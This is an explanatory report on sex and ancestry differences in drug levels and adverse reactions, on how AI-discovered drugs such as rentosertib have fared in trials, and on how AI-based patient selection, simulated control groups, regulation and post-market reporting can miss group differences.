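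Results by sex are still worth publishing because researchers can combine them across trials, but many trials don't report them. *Sex differences in pharmacokinetics predict adverse drug reactions in women* (Zucker and Prendergast, 2020) cites a review of 107 trials that were funded by the US National Institutes of Health and enrolled both sexes. Only 26% reported at least one outcome by sex or accounted for sex in the analysis. A 1993 law had required the agency's Phase III trials to include women, but it did not cover trials that companies funded on their own.

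### Sex differences in drug levels

Drug levels in the blood are easier to compare than rare reactions because every participant provides a measurement. On average, women weigh less than men, have proportionally more body fat, and clear some drugs more slowly through the kidneys, so the same dose can produce a higher level in women. But data on sex differences usually come from studies of only 12 to 24 healthy people. In a study with 12 men and 12 women, where drug levels vary by about 40% within each sex, a true difference of 20% would be detected only about one time in five. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if women's levels were about 60% higher than men's.

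Zucker and Prendergast searched more than 5,000 articles for drugs whose levels differ between the sexes and found 86. Levels were higher in women for 76 of them. For 59 of the drugs, clinical studies also recorded adverse drug reactions, which are unintended harmful effects at normal doses:

| Sex with higher drug levels | Drugs | More reactions in women | More reactions in men | No difference |
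|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52 | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Men | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The sex with the higher drug level also had more reactions for 52 of the 59 drugs, or 88%. This is weak evidence that drug levels predict reactions, because always guessing "women" would have been right for 54 drugs. The better evidence is that women had more reactions for 96% of the drugs that reached higher levels in women, but only 57% of those that reached higher levels in men. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, but the 57% figure is based on only seven drugs.

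The review also can't show how common sex differences are, because it left out every drug without one. A better source is a survey of 300 drug applications submitted to the FDA between 1994 and 2000. In 31% of the studies, drug levels differed by more than 20% between the sexes. The difference exceeded 40% for 11 drugs, but none had different dosing advice for women. A level 40% higher may be harmless if the toxic dose is ten times the usual dose, but dangerous if it is only one and a half times the usual dose.

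### Zolpidem

The sleeping pill zolpidem, often sold as Ambien, is the best-known example. The FDA approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. In January 2013 the agency halved the recommended starting dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for the ordinary tablet. By then it had data from driving tests and from trials that measured blood levels of the drug the next morning. Eight hours after a 10 mg dose, about 15% of women and 3% of men still had more than 50 nanograms per millilitre in their blood, a level the agency linked to impaired driving.

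Some researchers attributed the difference to body weight. Zucker and Prendergast reply that in an earlier study by Greenblatt and colleagues, women's total exposure was 40% to 50% higher than men's at the same dose, and weight explained only part of that gap.

In a 2019 review, Greenblatt and colleagues argued against the lower dose for women. They agreed that women clear zolpidem about 35% more slowly than men, but wrote that side effects in clinical trials did not differ by sex and that road tests found no impairment in either sex eight hours after 10 mg. In their view, halving the dose could leave some women with untreated insomnia.

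The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Total exposure equals the dose divided by the clearance rate. If women's clearance is 0.65 times men's, a woman who takes 10 mg has 1/0.65 = 1.54 times the exposure of a man on the same dose. At 5 mg she has 0.5/0.65 = 0.77 times his exposure, so the lower dose overcorrects, and matching the average man would take 6.5 mg. But the FDA was concerned about people with unusually high blood levels in the morning, not about the average, and doctors may still raise a woman's dose to 10 mg if 5 mg doesn't work. The difference in blood levels is well established, but the number of accidents it caused is uncertain.

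### Withdrawn drugs, and other reasons women have more reactions

In 2001 the US Government Accountability Office examined the ten prescription drugs withdrawn from the US market since 1997. Eight posed greater health risks for women than for men. Women used four of these eight more often than men did, which may explain why more women were harmed. Both sexes widely used the other four, including the allergy drug terfenadine, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm that women are more prone to.

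The remedy depends on why women have more reactions. If the only reason is that more women take the drug, changing their dose would not make it fairer. If each woman who takes it runs a higher risk than a man does, a lower dose or a warning could help. Ten drugs are too few to establish how often withdrawn drugs are worse for women.

Women have nearly twice men's risk of an adverse reaction across all medicines, according to Zucker and Prendergast. Part of the difference arises because women take more medicines, an average of 5.0 different ones a year compared with 3.7 for men. If every medicine carried the same risk, women would have 5.0/3.7 = 1.35 times as many reactions as men. Interactions between medicines could add more, but one analysis that adjusted for age, body mass index and the number of medicines still found a higher risk for women.

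Differences in reporting could also contribute to the gap between women and men. In British cohort studies of 48 drugs, women were 43% to 69% more likely than men to have a reaction recorded by their family doctor. People who visit the doctor more often have more opportunities to mention a side effect. Trials reduce this problem by asking everyone the same questions on the same schedule, and a placebo group shows how many symptoms each sex reports without the drug.

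### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

Companies now use AI to choose drug targets and design molecules, often with the kind of skewed laboratory data described in the previous section. The resulting drugs are tested in human trials, but so far on a small scale. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered trials since 2015 and 67 were still in trials in 2023.

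*Redefining drug discovery* (De, Chakraborty and Banerjee, 2026) reports that 21 of 24 such molecules had passed Phase I by the end of 2023. In Phase II, four of ten succeeded.

| Phase | AI-discovered molecules that succeeded | 95% interval | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | About 40% |

These figures come from an analysis by the consultancy BCG. Jayanth presents the analysis as an early sign of benefit in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, too few AI-designed drugs have completed clinical development to firmly compare their success rates with those of other drugs.

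Success in Phase I depends heavily on chemical properties that models can predict. Success in Phase II also depends on the choice of target, and good chemistry can't make up for a bad one. This may explain the gap between the phases. Many of the AI programmes also pursued well-understood targets, for which safety problems were less likely. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, conclude that AI has not yet reduced the failure rate of drugs in trials.

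A newer count, which IntuitionLabs (2026) attributes to a 2026 cancer conference, lists 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials. Sixty had completed Phase I but only eight had completed Phase II, and not necessarily successfully in either case.

The candidate closest to the US market is Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has given it a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, versus 14% on an existing drug of the same type. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, since its designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics. Its late-stage trials enrolled nearly 3,000 patients, so the limits in the first table apply to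 it too.

### Why a failed trial does not show biased data

Several prominent AI drugs have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Koay and colleagues, 2026) discusses programmes from Recursion, Exscientia and BenevolentAI. BenevolentAI's eczema cream was safe but relieved symptoms no better than a placebo. Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial.

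Biased data could have contributed to any of these failures, but the failures aren't evidence of bias. About 90% of drugs that enter trials never win approval, no matter how they were discovered. Companies also abandon drugs for reasons unrelated to the molecule. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after Phase I despite a good safety record, and lists competition and business strategy among the usual reasons for such decisions.

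To attribute a drug's failure to bias in the training data, a developer would need a more specific pattern, such as the drug working in patients who resemble the source of that data and failing in others. Showing this requires comparing the groups, which takes four times as many patients as testing the drug's average effect, and most Phase II trials are far too small. A successful trial doesn't rule out bias in the data either, because a drug can work well on average and poorly in a small group.

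### What rentosertib's trial left untested

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the leading drug for which AI both picked the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people.

The next trial had 71 patients at 22 sites in China, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Each patient followed one of three dosing schedules or took a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest single dose (95% interval from 10.9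 to 185.9). In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 mL, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6 (also reported by AJMC, a US medical news outlet).

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant. A rough check gives a weaker result. The difference is 118.7 mL, and the margins of error of the two groups (about 88 and 96 mL) combine to

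√(88² + 96²) ≈ 130 mL

The interval for the difference runs from about −11 to 249 mL, which just includes zero. The result is promising, but it doesn't settle whether the drug works and can't show whether the drug works equally well in men and women.

The safety data have similar limits. If none of 18 patients on a dose has a certain reaction, the true risk could still be 15%. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the patients also kept taking their usual medicines. This makes it harder to tell what caused the liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium that a few of them had.

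Xu and colleagues called for longer trials in a larger, more varied group of patients from around the world. The Phase III trial is longer and larger, with 320 patients over 52 weeks, but all 47 of its centres are in China (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient received a dose in September 2026. The trial will give good evidence for Chinese patients, whom trials run elsewhere often leave out, but it can't show how people with other ancestries, diets or usual treatments will respond. A separate 60-person trial planned in the United States could reveal a large difference in drug levels, but not a modest difference in benefit.

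### When AI chooses the patients or stands in for them

Developers also use AI to run trials. Software can search health records for eligible patients, or predict who will respond, get worse or drop out. Both uses can change who takes part. A search for patients with a certain diagnosis code, for instance, will miss people whose illness nobody recorded.

Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a drug trial, and 200 of them belong to group B. A model trained on past trials predicts that 60% of group A and 30% of group B will stay until the end, perhaps because past trial sites were harder for group B to reach. If the company running the trial invites only the people predicted to stay, it enrols 480 from group A and 60 from group B. Group B's share falls from 20% to 11%, and the trial is less likely to detect harm in that group. Even if the model's predictions are accurate, better transport to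 the clinic could have kept more of group B in the trial.

Simulated control groups can cause a more direct error. Instead of giving some patients a placebo, researchers use records of past patients to predict what would have happened to each participant without the drug. The estimated benefit is then

true benefit + (actual outcome without the drug − predicted outcome without the drug)

Suppose patients in group B would lose 150 mL of lung capacity in a year without treatment and 100 mL on the drug, a true benefit of 50 mL. If the model learned mostly from group A, whose disease progresses faster, it might predict that untreated patients in group B would lose 200 mL. The drug would then appear to prevent 100 mL of loss, twice its real benefit. Enrolling more patients would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

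A randomized placebo group prevents the error, because both arms contain the same kinds of people. Researchers can still use the predictions to adjust the results for each patient's expected course. If the model is poor, the adjustment helps less, but it doesn't create a false benefit in a reasonably large trial. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) endorsed such a method in 2022.

### Checks that could come earlier

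A company could learn about many sex differences before Phase III by designing its dose studies to find them. If drug levels vary by 40% within each sex, a study would need about 76 women and 76 men for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference, or about 23 of each for a 40% difference. The company could also take two or three blood samples from each of several hundred patients in later trials and combine them in a statistical model. Zucker and Prendergast found that such analyses rarely reached doctors. Of more than 2,500 drugs in a standard US reference book, fewer than 4% had such analyses on their labels.

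Genetic testing can explain differences in drug response that ancestry predicts only roughly. The blood thinner clopidogrel works only after the body converts it to an active form, and the enzyme CYP2C19 does much of that conversion. According to the drug's US label, about 2% of white patients, 4% of Black patients and 14% of Chinese patients have two non-working copies of the gene for this enzyme. A 300-person trial would include about six such people if all the participants were white and 42 if all were Chinese. A company that tests volunteers' genes can instead recruit 20 people with two non-working copies and 20 with none, whatever their ancestry, and compare their drug levels.

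Enrolment targets help most when a company bases them on the risk it wants to rule out. If a group makes up 4% of the population, matching that share would put 120 of its members in a 3,000-person trial. But to rule out a reaction that affects 1% of the group, the trial needs about 300 of its members taking the drug.

An independent committee usually reviews the safety data during the trial, and it could review each group separately. Suppose six participants have liver damage, and three of them belong to a group that makes up 4% of those on the drug. If the group had no extra risk, the chance of three or more of the six cases being in it would be only about 0.1%, so even three cases can be a strong warning. But a committee that checks 20 groups for 20 reactions makes 400 comparisons, and the chance of at least one such one-in-a-thousand coincidence is then about a third. The committee needs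 to allow for repeated checks, as with monthly monitoring of a model. It could respond to a warning with extra blood tests for the group before deciding whether to stop giving its members the drug.

### What regulators ask for

Since 1998, US rules have required companies to break down safety and effectiveness data by sex, age and race when they apply for approval, but they don't require companies to enrol enough people in each group to give a clear answer. A 2022 law requires enrolment goals for Phase III trials and a plan for meeting them, but this takes effect only 180 days after the FDA issues final guidance. The agency published a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it after a court order. It then missed the June 2025 deadline for a final version.

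In the European Union, drug trial participants should represent the people likely to use the medicine, for example by sex and age, unless the company justifies an exception. EU law sets no general minimum for any group.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency asks companies to define what a model is for, judge how much harm a wrong answer could do, and test the model accordingly, including checking whether its data suit the intended patients. The guidance would apply to a simulated control group but not to drug discovery, so a company would not have to explain which cell lines it used to find a drug's target. The EMA's 2024 paper on AI does cover discovery. The agency considers the risk to patients at that stage generally low, but asks companies to check the data if the results form part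 of their evidence for approval. In January 2026, the two agencies published ten shared, non-binding principles for AI in drug development.

Mirakhori and Niazi (2025), in *Harnessing the AI/ML in Drug and Biological Products Discovery and Development*, argued that both agencies should be more specific about how to find errors and bias in data. A requirement to report a model's errors separately for each group in the trial would be a useful addition.

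### What safety reports miss after approval

Once a drug is on sale, far more people take it, and regulators collect reports of suspected reactions. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, combines reports from many countries but doesn't record how many women and men took each drug. For the migraine drug zolmitriptan, it held about five reports from women for every one from men, but women also have migraines more often.

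Zucker and Prendergast compared VigiBase reports with clinical studies for the 59 drugs in their table. They counted a drug as affecting one sex more if the ratio of women's to men's reports was above 1.2 or below 0.8. The reports matched the clinical finding for only 33 drugs. For 15 others, the reports showed no clear difference although the studies had found one, and for 11 they indicated a difference that the studies contradicted. For example, clinical studies found more bleeding in women on the blood thinner warfarin, but VigiBase had slightly fewer reports from women than from men.

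Analysts can partly correct for unequal use of a drug by comparing the share of each group's reports that mention a given reaction. Suppose a drug has 3,000 reports from women, of which 60 mention bleeding, and 1,000 from men, of which 10 do. Women have six times as many bleeding reports, but bleeding appears in 2% of women's reports and 1% of men's, a ratio of two. This removes the effect of more women taking the drug, as long as the likelihood of reporting bleeding, relative to other reactions, is the same for both sexes. Insurance and health records are better for estimating risk because they show how many people filled a prescription. The FDA searches such records through a system called Sentinel, but the records often lack reliable data on race.

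Reports are worst at revealing that a drug works less well for some people. A patient whose body can't activate clopidogrel may have a heart attack that the drug should have prevented, but to the doctor it looks like a result of the heart disease the patient already had. Clopidogrel went on sale in the United States in 1997, and the FDA added its most prominent type of warning about these patients in 2010.
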